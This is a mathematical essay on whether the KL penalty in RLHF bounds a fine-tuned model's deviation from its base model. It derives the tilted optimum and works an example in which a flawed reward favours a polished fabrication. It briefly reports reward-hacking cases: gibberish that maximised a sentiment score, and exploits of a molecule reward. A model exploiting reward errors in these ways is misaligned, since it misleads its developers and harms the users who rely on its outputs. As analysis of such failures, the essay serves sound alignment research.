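# Is the KL penalty in fine-tuning justified as bounded deviation from a base model?

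## The penalised objective and the argument for it

Language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then fine-tune them, training them further so that their responses score well by some measure of quality. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the measure comes from people's judgements about which responses are better. This training favours whatever scores well, including text that nobody wanted, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that fine-tuning started from. They usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory also known as relative entropy.

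Lambert describes this penalty as the one in most RLHF implementations as of 2026 (*Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF), but also lists several recent recipes that leave it out (*Lecture 10*). The argument for the penalty is that people already know roughly how the starting model behaves, so a new model that stays close to it should have few bad surprises. How far that reasoning holds depends on how "close" is defined and on what the starting model and the score are like.

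### The objective

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The product of those probabilities along a response y = (y1, y2, y3, …) is the probability of the whole response:

π(y) = π(y1) · π(y2 | y1) · π(y3 | y1, y2) · …

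A network that only ever picks next tokens therefore also defines a probability distribution over complete responses. (The prompt stays fixed here and drops out of the notation; real training averages over many prompts.)

The base model, π0, is the fixed distribution that fine-tuning starts from. It is usually a model that has already had some supervised training in following instructions. The policy, π, starts as a copy of π0, and training is meant to raise its reward, r(y), which in RLHF is supplied by a second network. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four responses at a time, asked them to choose the best, and fitted r so that the chance of response i being chosen was proportional to exp(r(yi)). The reward is thus an estimate, and it can differ from the true utility, V(y), which is how good the response is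 by the designers' standard.

The penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E averages over responses drawn from the policy. The coefficient β is a price: the amount of reward that one unit of divergence costs. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the base model's own responses and set β to 0.1 for summarising news articles. At that price, ten units of divergence cost one standard deviation of reward.

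Without the penalty, the best policy is degenerate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring response, even when the reward is perfect. Ziegler and colleagues tested an imperfect reward by fine-tuning a model to continue passages from novels in a way that a sentiment classifier would call positive. With no penalty, the model continued quite different passages with the same meaningless string of words, in which "These" and "easily" each appeared three times in a row. The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictability, and the output was still gibberish. The policy therefore needs some pull toward ordinary language as well as variety.

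### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions q and p over the same responses,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

which is the average, under q, of the log of the density ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out the condition for the definition to make sense: wherever q gives a response positive probability, p must do so too. Otherwise the divergence is infinite.

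Suppose a base model replies to some prompt politely with probability 0.99 and with an insult with probability 0.01, and fine-tuning produces a policy that insults half the time. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats.

Swapping the arguments gives

KL(π0‖π) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats.

The gap widens at the extremes, where the penalty is small for dropping an old habit and large for acquiring a new one. A policy that gives up insults altogether has KL(π‖π0) = ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, while KL(π0‖π) is infinite. A policy that takes up a response to which the base model gives zero probability has an infinite KL(π‖π0), however seldom it uses the response. Ordinary language models give every token some positive probability, so in practice the divergence is large but finite.

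Fine-tuning uses KL(π‖π0), which practitioners call the reverse direction, and much of its appeal for safety comes from its asymmetry. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) criticise the penalty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, but they grant that it robustly keeps the policy close to the base model, because it rises sharply when the policy often does something that the base model almost never does. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that swapping the arguments changes which policy is best, even with the same reward and the same β.

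For long responses nobody can add up the sum over every possible text, but the token-by-token structure helps. The probability of a response is a product, so the log of the density ratio is a sum with one term per token. Average the term for token t over the policy's choice of that token, with the earlier tokens held fixed, and the result is a KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives

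KL(π‖π0) = Σt E[ KL( π(· | y1…yt−1) ‖ π0(· | y1…yt−1) ) ],

with the earlier tokens drawn from the policy. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) has the proof in a few lines. It assumes a fixed length, but *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) notes that treating the end-of-response marker as one more token covers responses of any length.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that the earlier tokens always come from the distribution in the first position, here the policy. The penalty therefore weights the divergence at each token by how often the policy produces the tokens before it. In the insults example, suppose that the first token settles whether a reply is polite. After a polite opening the policy and the base model continue identically, but after an insulting one their second tokens differ by a further 2 nats. The policy opens with an insult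 half the time, so the total is 1.614 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.614 nats. If the base model had written the openings, those 2 nats would have counted only one time in a hundred.

The total in the formula also doesn't depend on how the divergence is spread across tokens, so a slight change of style throughout a response can incur the same penalty as a single drastic decision. A response of 200 tokens with 0.05 nats of divergence at each comes to 10 nats. So does a response that follows the base model exactly except at one token, where the policy always makes a choice that the base model would make about once in 22,000 times.

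### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty predates large language models. KL control, a branch of control theory, studies agents that maximise a reward but are penalised for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, found that it repeated notes excessively, and fine-tuned it on a reward built from hand-written rules of melody. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL(π‖π0), which is the objective above divided by β, written here as c. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. They combined the reward with the penalty because hand-written rewards are rarely complete and training on data alone had produced dull tunes. In a second experiment, on strings that encode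 drug-like molecules, the model could exploit the reward by writing a lone nitrogen atom over and over, or a long chain of carbons, apparently even with the penalty in place, and Jaques and colleagues had to patch the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward learned from people and a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People preferred continuations from the model fine-tuned with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time. For some runs, they set a target for KL(π‖π0) instead of fixing β. A controller raised β when the divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. This comes close to setting a KL budget, an upper limit on the divergence.

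Their paper gives three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which preserves variety. It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid. It is also part of the task itself, because the human raters judged only style, and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Only the second reason is an argument about safety. The third treats resemblance to the base model as valuable in itself.

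### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument for the penalty is roughly as follows. Maximising the penalised objective moves the policy toward the tilted target, a distribution proportional to π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the base model with its high-reward responses made more likely. The network gets close to that target. Since the result has not moved far from the base model, whatever the base model almost never did remains rare. Cohen and colleagues put this last step in terms of very bad outcomes, saying that the penalty keeps them very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base model. The argument depends on seven premises, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

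1. The tilted target is the right aim. Korbak and colleagues defend it as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. That accounts for the shape of the formula. It does not settle whether designers should want this distribution, or at which β.

2. The trial family comes close to the target. A given network can represent only some distributions, and these make up its trial family. Korbak and colleagues accept that the tilted target may lie outside it.

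3. Training reaches the best policy that the family contains. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each level of divergence and found their trained policies well short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

4. Small KL means small harm. The divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, and harm depends on what the responses do. A coding error once reversed the sign of Ziegler and colleagues' reward while leaving the pull toward natural language intact. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text from any opening, however innocent, because the labellers had given such text their lowest ratings.

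5. Reward error is tame. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, observe that a reward learned from data always has some error, and that developers add the penalty in the hope of good results anyway. The hope is reasonable only if the error stays modest in the places that the policy can reach cheaply.

6. The base model is trustworthy. What designers trust is usually some human conduct, such as that of careful writers, and the base model is a network's imitation of it. Cohen and colleagues call the conduct itself the trusted policy, and they stress that closeness to the imitation does not guarantee closeness to the original.

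7. The model generates everything that is scored. This is true of a melody or a chat reply, where, as Jaques and colleagues note, the tokens written so far fully determine the next state. When a model runs code or searches the web, some of what follows comes from outside, and the policy's probabilities no longer cover the whole record.

Proofs can settle some items on this list, mainly those about distributions and what minimises a given quantity. The size of a reward model's errors and the quality of a base model depend on the particular system and have to be measured.

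### A four-response example

A made-up case small enough to work by hand is useful for testing these premises. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses.

| Response | Base probability π0 | Reward r | True utility V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.049 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.001 | 6 | −4 |

A might be a bland answer, B a useful one, and C an excellent one that the base model rarely produces. D is a polished fabrication that reads better than the other three but does real damage to anyone who relies on it. The reward equals true utility for A, B and C, and exceeds it by 10 for D.

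The error would be hard to spot in advance. The base model's responses have an average reward of 0.354 and an average true utility of 0.344, a difference most checks would miss. If the designers collected 500 responses from the base model for people to judge, there would be about a 61% chance that none of them was D. Yet with β at zero, the highest-scoring policy always writes D, which has a reward of 6 and a true utility of −4.

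## Deriving the Boltzmann-form optimum

With any positive β, the best policy for the four-response prompt no longer always writes D but spreads its probability over all four responses, and a short formula gives the shares:

π\*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This optimum is the tilted target. We can derive its formula with calculus, then use a few lines of algebra to prove that every other policy achieves a lower value of the objective and to calculate the exact gap.

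### By a Lagrange multiplier

Let q be any distribution over a finite list of responses. The task is to choose the numbers q(y) that maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ q(y) · log( q(y)/π0(y) ),

subject to their adding up to one. Lagrange's method builds that condition into the objective: subtract μ · (Σ q(y) − 1), where μ is a number to find later, and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero. The derivative of q · log(q/π0) is log(q/π0) + 1, so

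r(y) − β · log( q(y)/π0(y) ) − β − μ = 0, which gives q(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−1 − μ/β).

The last factor is the same for every response. Since the probabilities must sum to one, this factor equals 1/Z, which gives the tilted target.

Expected reward is linear in q and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so J is strictly concave. The point where its derivative is zero is therefore its unique maximum, not a minimum or a saddle point. *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2022), which treats the same problem with a loss in place of a reward, ends its proof with this check.

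The derivative condition means that, at the optimum, r(y) − β · log(q(y)/π0(y)) has the same value, β · log Z, for every response. This quantity is the response's reward minus a penalty for making it more likely than it was under π0. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first would raise J.

### By completing the divergence

The other derivation starts from the formula for π\* and needs no calculus. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

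r(y) = β · log( π\*(y)/π0(y) ) + β · log Z.

Substitute this into J. The terms in log π0 cancel, and for every distribution q with a finite penalty

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π\*. So J(q) is at most β · log Z, and only the tilted target reaches that value. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains this result and several related ones by the same kind of substitution, using only the non-negativity of KL divergence.

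Korbak and colleagues write the relation as J ∝ −KL(π‖π\*), but it is affine, with an additive constant that they mention only in their appendix. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it matters whenever somebody uses the value of J. If J were proportional to −KL(π‖π\*), it would be zero at the optimum and negative everywhere else. In the four-response example at β = 1, J is 0.763 at the optimum and 0.354 for the untouched base model. The constant also varies from prompt to prompt, because Z does, so a higher J on one prompt than on another doesn't show that the policy is nearer to its target there.

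The exact form implies that a policy whose J is ε below the maximum lies ε/β nats from the target. With the coefficient Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news, β = 0.1, a policy that falls short by a tenth of a standard deviation of reward is still one nat away. When β is small, a training curve can therefore look flat while the policy is still some way from the target.

### The penalty and the distance to the target

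The derivation now involves two relative entropies, which are easy to confuse because both have q in the first position. KL(q‖π0) is the penalty, and KL(q‖π\*) is the distance to the target. Fine-tuning minimises the distance to the target. Minimising the penalty alone would leave the base model unchanged, since KL(q‖π0) is lowest when q is the base model.

In the example at β = 1, an ideal training run starts at the base model, with a penalty of 0 and a distance to the target of 0.409 nats. It ends with a penalty of 1.020 nats and a distance of 0. The policy moves further from the base model as it gets closer to the target. A policy that always writes D has a penalty of 6.908 nats, so its J is 6 − 6.908 = −0.908, which is lower than the base model's J.

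So "minimising relative entropy" is an accurate description of KL-penalised fine-tuning, but the thing it brings the policy close to is the tilted target. How far that target lies from the base model is a separate matter, which the reward, the base model and β settle between them:

KL(π\*‖π0) = E[r]/β − log Z, with the average taken under π\*.

Nothing in either derivation makes this number small.

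### The example at three prices

For β = 1, multiply each base probability by the exponential of its reward, add up the products to get Z, and divide.

| Response | π0 | exp(r) | Product | Share under π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.7000 | 32.6% |
| B | 0.250 | 2.718 | 0.6796 | 31.7% |
| C | 0.049 | 7.389 | 0.3621 | 16.9% |
| D | 0.001 | 403.429 | 0.4034 | 18.8% |
| Sum | 1.000 | | Z = 2.1451 | 100% |

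The average reward under the target is 0.317 · 1 + 0.169 · 2 + 0.188 · 6 = 1.783, and log Z is 0.763, so the divergence from the base model is 1.783 − 0.763 = 1.020 nats. We can check this with the equal-net-reward condition. D is 188 times as likely as under the base model, so its net reward is 6 − ln 188 = 0.763. A is 0.466 times as likely, so its net reward is also 0 − ln 0.466 = 0.763.

The same steps for two other values of β give the following.

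| β | Z | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL(π\*‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.265 | 55.3% | 32.6% | 10.5% | 1.6% | 0.631 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 2.145 | 32.6% | 31.7% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 1.783 | 1.020 |
| 0.5 | 167.98 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 96.9% | 5.856 | 6.589 |

D goes from a curiosity to nearly everything while β falls by a factor of four. The reason is easiest to see in the log of the odds between D and A:

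log( π\*(D)/π\*(A) ) = log( π0(D)/π0(A) ) + ( r(D) − r(A) )/β = −6.55 + 6/β.

Under the base model, D's log-probability is 6.55 nats below A's, and this gap doesn't depend on β. D's reward advantage over A is divided by β, so its effect grows without limit as β approaches zero. D becomes more likely than A when β falls below about 0.92, and it has more than half of the total probability when β is below about 0.78.

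Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a simpler but similar case with one good output and a group of bad ones. The base model produces the bad outputs with total probability ε, and a faulty judge overrates them by a margin γ. In the notation used here, the bad outputs hold half of the target's probability once β falls to γ / log((1−ε)/ε). For ε = 0.001 and γ = 6, this β is 0.87. D reaches that share only at a somewhat lower β because B and C also gain from the tilt.

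The tilt preserves the base model's relative probabilities among responses with equal reward. If two correct answers have equal reward and the base model makes one three times as likely as the other, the target keeps that ratio. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, contrast this with self-distillation, where a copy of the model that is given a correct answer acts as teacher. They show that the optimum of self-distillation can increase the ratio.

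### The same formula in physics and probability

The name "Boltzmann form" comes from statistical physics. If each response y has energy −r(y) and β is the temperature, in units where Boltzmann's constant is one, then −J(q) is a free energy, the average energy plus the temperature times KL(q‖π0). By the Gibbs variational principle, the equilibrium distribution minimizes the free energy, and the minimum is −β · log Z. When the base model is uniform over k responses, KL(q‖π0) is log k minus the entropy of q, so the free energy is, up to a constant, the textbook expression of energy minus temperature times entropy. The equilibrium distribution stays near the base model at high temperature and collapses onto the lowest-energy state at low temperature. Physical systems reach equilibrium by themselves, but a fine-tuned network may not be in equilibrium, because it gets there only if training takes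 it there.

*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) traces the concrete meaning of relative entropy to a counting argument that Boltzmann made in 1877. If n independent samples are drawn from a distribution p, the probability that their frequencies match another distribution q is, to leading order, exp(−n · KL(q‖p)). For the target at β = 1, the average penalty is only 1.02 nats per response, but the exponent for a hundred responses is about −102, so the base model would essentially never produce, by chance, a batch that looked like the fine-tuned policy's output.

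Probability theorists know the identity as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any bounded function f and any distribution p,

log E_p[exp(f)] = max over q of { E_q[f] − KL(q‖p) },

and the maximum is at q proportional to p · exp(f). Setting p = π0 and f = r/β and multiplying by β gives the maximum of J. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) dates the formula to the 1950s at the latest. Kullback included the finite case as an exercise in a 1959 book, Donsker and Varadhan usually get the credit for the general case (1976), and Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. According to Dymetman, researchers working on language models then largely found it again for themselves.

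The function f need not be a reward. If f measures harm, the right-hand side describes the policy that does the most harm for a given amount of divergence, which is the base model tilted towards harmful responses. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses this kind of tilt to pick the most adverse mixture of possible environment models within a limit on KL divergence. The same formula therefore gives both the best and the worst policy near the base model, and which one a developer gets depends on how the reward relates to true utility.

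### From a penalty to a budget

Developers may prefer to fix how far the policy can move instead of the price of moving. The problem is then to maximise E_q[r] subject to KL(q‖π0) ≤ b, where b is the KL budget. Suppose that the tilted target for some β has a divergence of exactly b, and let q be any other policy within the budget. Since J(q) is below J(π\*),

E_q[r] − E_π\*[r] < β · ( KL(q‖π0) − b ) ≤ 0.

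So the tilted target also has the highest average reward that the budget allows. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) states that, for language models, the budgeted problem has a unique solution, a tilt of the base model whose coefficient depends on the budget.

The converse would require a matching β for every budget. *LEGO-OPD* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models from several teachers, shows when one exists. Its theorem is about choosing the next token, but the argument needs only a finite set and a base distribution that is positive everywhere on it. If the reward isn't the same for all responses, then as β falls from infinity towards zero, the target's divergence strictly increases from 0 towards −log π0(M), where M is the set of responses with the highest reward. Each budget strictly between those limits therefore corresponds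 to exactly one β, and each positive β to one budget.

In the example, the ceiling is −ln 0.001, or 6.908 nats. A budget of 8 nats would not bind, because always writing D fits within it, so the matching β is zero. A budget of zero permits only the base model, and no finite β enforces that. The ceiling is much higher for long texts. If the top-scoring response has 200 tokens and the base model would choose each of them a third of the time, the ceiling is 200 · ln 3, or about 220 nats, far above the targets of 6 and 10 that Ziegler and colleagues set.

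One way to find the matching β is to minimise β · b + β · log Z over β. The minimum value is the best average reward within a budget b. With b = 1.020 in the example, the expression is 2.510 at β = 2, 1.783 at β = 1 and 3.072 at β = 0.5. The minimum is at β = 1 and equals the average reward already computed. *SPO* (2024), a reinforcement-learning method that plans by sampling, sets its temperature by minimising a function of this kind.

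It gives a practical reason to prefer the budget, which is less sensitive to the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward at fixed β has the same effect as halving β, so in the example D would rise from 18.8% to 96.9% even though the ranking of the responses had not changed. Under a fixed budget, the matching β also doubles, so the policy stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy under either scheme.

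Predicting the divergence that a given β will produce is harder. For large β, the expansion in *LEGO-OPD* approximates it as the variance of the reward under the base model divided by 2β². That variance is 0.357 in the example, so the estimate is 0.045 nats at β = 2, where the true value is 0.080, and 0.178 nats at β = 1, where the true value is 1.020. The approximation fails because it mainly reflects the base model's typical responses, while most of the movement at β = 1 comes from D.

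When training covers many prompts, a single β matches a limit on the *average* divergence across them, so individual prompts can exceed that limit. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a related constraint and notes that the matching coefficient generally depends on the prompt, the reward and the base model. Suppose a second prompt is identical to the example except that D doesn't exist and the other three responses split its probability in proportion to their own. At β = 0.5, the target for that prompt is 1.10 nats from its base model, while the target for the prompt with D is 6.59 nats away. The average is 3.85 nats, and a developer who watched only that figure would miss that the prompt with the fabrication accounts for 86% of the total.

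Yang and colleagues also prove that any policy that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best average reward must be within ε/β nats of the tilted target, whatever method produced it. They apply this to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, without any fine-tuning. If the tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens, best-of-N sampling with N = exp(b) approaches the tilted target as responses get longer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models in which earlier tokens influence later ones, but shows only that the divergence per token vanishes, so the total over a long response could still be sizeable.

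### What the proof assumes

Both derivations need Z to be finite. For real text it is, because the vocabulary is finite and developers cap the length of responses, so Z is a sum of finitely many finite terms. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this setting. Without a cap on length, Z is still finite if the reward has an upper bound, as Dymetman notes. Heavy-tailed rewards can make Z infinite and belong in the discussion of wrong rewards. Even a finite Z can be hard to estimate. At β = 0.5, D contributes 162.8 of the total 168.0, so an estimate from a few hundred base-model responses that happened not to include D would be about 5.2.

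The proof also assumes that the policy puts no probability where the base model has none, which holds trivially for ordinary language models. The exception is when the penalty uses a base distribution truncated by a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens. The discarded responses then have probability zero, and even a very large reward cannot raise it, because π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is zero whenever π0(y) is.

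The derivation also assumes that the reward is fixed, meaning that r(y) is one number for each response, whatever the policy does elsewhere. Finite text doesn't guarantee this, and some training schemes deliberately violate it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues test a bonus that rewards a response for using different concepts from the other responses in the same batch. The value of a response then depends on what else the policy tends to write, so expected reward is no longer linear in q and the formula for π\* doesn't apply as it stands. Retraining the reward model halfway through a run also changes the target, though the formula holds for each version of the reward separately.

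Finally, the derivations let q range over every distribution, but no network can represent them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token responses, and specifying an arbitrary distribution over them takes nearly as many numbers, far more than a network with a trillion parameters contains. The identity for J still holds for each policy the network can represent, so J still ranks those policies by their distance to π\*, but how close the best of them comes to π\* depends on the network.

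## Minimising over the distributions a network can represent

Physicists faced this problem before fine-tuning existed. The equilibrium distribution of a piece of iron has a simple formula, but its normalising constant is unknown because the iron contains too many interacting atomic magnets for anyone to add up the weights of all their arrangements. Physicists can instead choose a set of simpler distributions, called the trial family, and search it for the member closest to the equilibrium distribution. KL-penalised fine-tuning is the same kind of search, where the target is the tilted distribution and the trial family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

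### Trial families in physics

Write H(y) for the energy of an arrangement y and T for the temperature. The equilibrium distribution p again has the Boltzmann form, and its free energy is F = −T · log Σ exp(−H(y)/T). Any distribution q gives an upper bound on F:

F ≤ E_q[H] + T · Σ q(y) · log q(y).

This is the Gibbs–Bogoliubov–Feynman inequality, and physicists call its right-hand side the variational free energy. *Self-Consistent Field Theory of Inhomogeneous Polymeric Systems* (2019) derives it from the fact that the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. *Mean Field Approach for a Statistical Mechanical Model of Proteins* gives a version suited to calculation, F ≤ F0 + ⟨H − H0⟩0, where H0 is an energy function simple enough to solve, F0 is its free energy, and the brackets are an average over the equilibrium distribution of H0.

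The two sides of the inequality differ by T · KL(q‖p), so lowering the bound brings q closer to p. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, derive the inequality from this divergence and point out that it doesn't help when q can be any distribution, because the minimum is then p itself. The inequality becomes useful when q is restricted to a family for which we can compute the sums.

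The simplest such family treats the particles as independent. A trial system of non-interacting particles always gives the mean-field approximation, as *A brief account of the Ising and Ising-like models* (2015) explains, and a fictitious external field replaces the pull of the neighbours. For example, suppose two magnets can each point up or down, with energy −2 when they agree and +2 when they disagree, at T = 1. In equilibrium, both point up 49.1% of the time, both point down 49.1% of the time, and they disagree 1.8% of the time. No pair of independent magnets can have these probabilities. In the best independent pair, each magnet points up with probability 0.979, so both are up 95.8% of the time. The mirror image, with both usually down, is equally good.

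The variational free energy of either solution is −2.04, and the true free energy is −2.71. The gap of 0.67 nats is close to ln 2, the increase caused by leaving out one of two equally likely patterns. The average energy is −1.83 and the true value is −1.93, so comparing them gives little sign that half of the system's behaviour is missing.

### Variational inference

Statisticians use the same method under the name variational inference. They have a prior over unknown quantities z and a likelihood for some data x, and they want the posterior, p(z | x). Its normalising constant, p(x), is called the evidence. It is the sum of prior times likelihood over every possible z, which is often too large to compute. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe the alternative, which is to choose a family of distributions and look for the member with the lowest KL(q‖posterior).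 Nobody can compute that divergence either, since it contains log p(x), so statisticians maximise

ELBO(q) = E_q[log likelihood] − KL(q‖prior).

This equals log p(x) minus the divergence, so it never exceeds log p(x) and is called the evidence lower bound. It reaches log p(x) only if the family contains the posterior, which, according to *Nonparametric variational inference* (2012), it usually doesn't. Blei and colleagues add that the method generally underestimates the posterior's variance because of the direction of the divergence. The two magnets are a small example of this underestimation, which comes from the same asymmetry as in the insults example.

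### The correspondence with fine-tuning

If the base model replaces the prior and exp(r/β) replaces the likelihood, the ELBO becomes E[r]/β − KL(π‖π0), which is J/β. Korbak and colleagues derive the penalised objective this way in their appendix. They treat the exponentiated reward as a probability, which requires that no reward exceed zero. If there is a highest possible reward, subtracting it from every reward meets this requirement without changing the policy.

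In the four-response example at β = 1, subtracting 6 from each reward turns the reward into a filter that always accepts D and accepts C 1.8% of the time, B 0.7% and A 0.2%. The evidence is then the probability that the filter accepts a draw from the base model, about 0.53%, and the tilted target is the distribution of accepted draws.

| | Physics | Variational inference | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
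| Target | Equilibrium distribution | Posterior | Tilted target π\* |
| Ingredients | Energy, temperature | Prior, likelihood | Base model, reward, β |
| Typical trial family | Independent particles | Independent unknowns | Whatever the network can represent |
| Objective | Variational free energy (minimise) | ELBO (maximise) | J (maximise) |
| Best value over all distributions | F | log p(x) | β · log Z |
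| Shortfall of q | T · KL(q‖p) | KL(q‖posterior) | β · KL(q‖π\*) |

The last row shows the method's strength and its main weakness. Since β · log Z is the same for every policy, a developer can use J to rank policies without knowing Z. But J alone doesn't show how far the best policy is from the target. If the best policy a network can represent has a J of 0.576, the target could be almost identical to it or many nats away, depending on a log Z that nobody has computed. Physicists are in the same position. *Variational Principle of Bogoliubov and Generalized Mean Fields in Many-Particle Interacting Systems* (2015) defines improving the approximation strictly as lowering the upper bound.

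### A network that cannot tell C from D

A restricted version of the four-response example has exactly that J. Suppose the network cannot distinguish C, the excellent answer, from D, the polished fabrication. Any change to the network then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at the base model's 49 to 1. The trial family is all distributions with q(C) = 49 · q(D).

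For such a network, C and D are a single option with a base probability of 0.05 and an average reward of 0.98 · 2 + 0.02 · 6 = 2.08. At β = 1 the tilt formula gives weights of 0.700 for A, 0.680 for B and 0.05 · exp(2.08) = 0.400 for the pair, which add up to 1.780.

| Response | Exact target | Best restricted policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.326 | 0.393 |
| B | 0.317 | 0.382 |
| C | 0.169 | 0.220 |
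| D | 0.188 | 0.0045 |
| Objective J | 0.763 | 0.576 |

The objective falls by 0.187. Computed directly, KL(q‖π\*) is also 0.187 nats, the sum of 0.0734, 0.0713, 0.0588 and −0.0168 for A, B, C and D.

In this case the distance also splits exactly into two parts, because the restriction is a linear equation in the probabilities. The base model belongs to the trial family and lies 0.409 nats from the target. The best possible training removes 0.222 nats, and the other 0.187 remain because the network cannot represent the target. Balsubramani (2025), in *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families*, calls the closest member of such a family an information projection and shows that it is the original distribution with a further exponential tilt. Here the further tilt is equivalent to changing the rewards of C and D from 2 and 6 to 2.08 each.

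Average true utility, the designers' standard, is 0.805 for the restricted policy and −0.098 for the exact optimum. The restricted policy does better only because D is bad. If D's true utility had matched its reward of 6, the average would have been 0.850 with the restriction and 1.783 without it. A limited network is therefore not a safety measure, since whether it helps depends on which responses it fails to distinguish.

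### The target one token at a time

Real networks choose tokens, so to represent the tilted target they would have to match its next-token probabilities. Let s be a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far. Adding up π\*(y) over every response that begins with s gives

π\*(s) = π0(s) · E[ exp(r/β) | s ] / Z,

where the average runs over the base model's continuations of s. The soft value of the prefix is

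W(s) = β · log E[ exp(r/β) | s ],

so π\*(s) = π0(s) · exp(W(s)/β) / Z. Write the same equation for s followed by a token a, and divide it by the one for s:

π\*(a | s) = π0(a | s) · exp(W(sa)/β) / exp(W(s)/β).

The target thus multiplies each token's base probability by exp(soft value/β), and the denominator makes the results sum to one. The soft value of a complete response is its reward, and the soft value of an empty prefix is β · log Z, the maximum of J. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent result for more general targets. It also shows that the soft values obey a recursion familiar from reinforcement learning, in which the value of a prefix depends only on the values of its one-token extensions.

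Suppose that each of the four responses is two tokens long, and that the first token separates A and B from C and D. At β = 1 the soft value is 0.37 after the opening that leads to A or B, and 2.73 after the one that leads to C or D. The target therefore takes the second opening with probability 0.05 · exp(2.73)/2.145, or 35.7%, and then continues to D 52.7% of the time. The base model's continuations of that opening have an average reward of 2.08, which is the value that determined the restricted network's behaviour. The soft value is 0.65 higher because the target can also favour D over C at the second token. The soft value of this opening approaches the average, 2.08, when β is large and the best reward, 6, when β is close to zero. At β = 0.5 it is 4.05.

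Zhao and colleagues describe the target as non-causal because the right probability for the next token depends on text that hasn't been generated yet, whereas the base model predicts the next token from the prefix alone. Calculating the target's probability requires a sum over every possible continuation, and with 200 tokens to go and a vocabulary of 50,000 there are more than 10^939 of them.

A network may be unable to represent the target distribution even when the reward is easy to compute. For example, a prompt might give the product of two large primes and ask for the smaller one. The reward is high only for the correct answer, and β is low enough for that reward to outweigh the answer's tiny base probability. Checking an answer takes one division, but the target puts nearly all its probability on the correct first digit, so a network that represented it would in effect have to factor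 the number before writing anything.

Small errors in the soft values also accumulate. Like the penalty, the distance from the target, KL(q‖π\*), is a sum with one term per token. If a policy acts on soft values that are wrong by at most ε, each term can be as large as ε²/(2β²). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation on the reward scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, this bound is 0.125 nats per token, so the total for a 200-token response could reach 25 nats.

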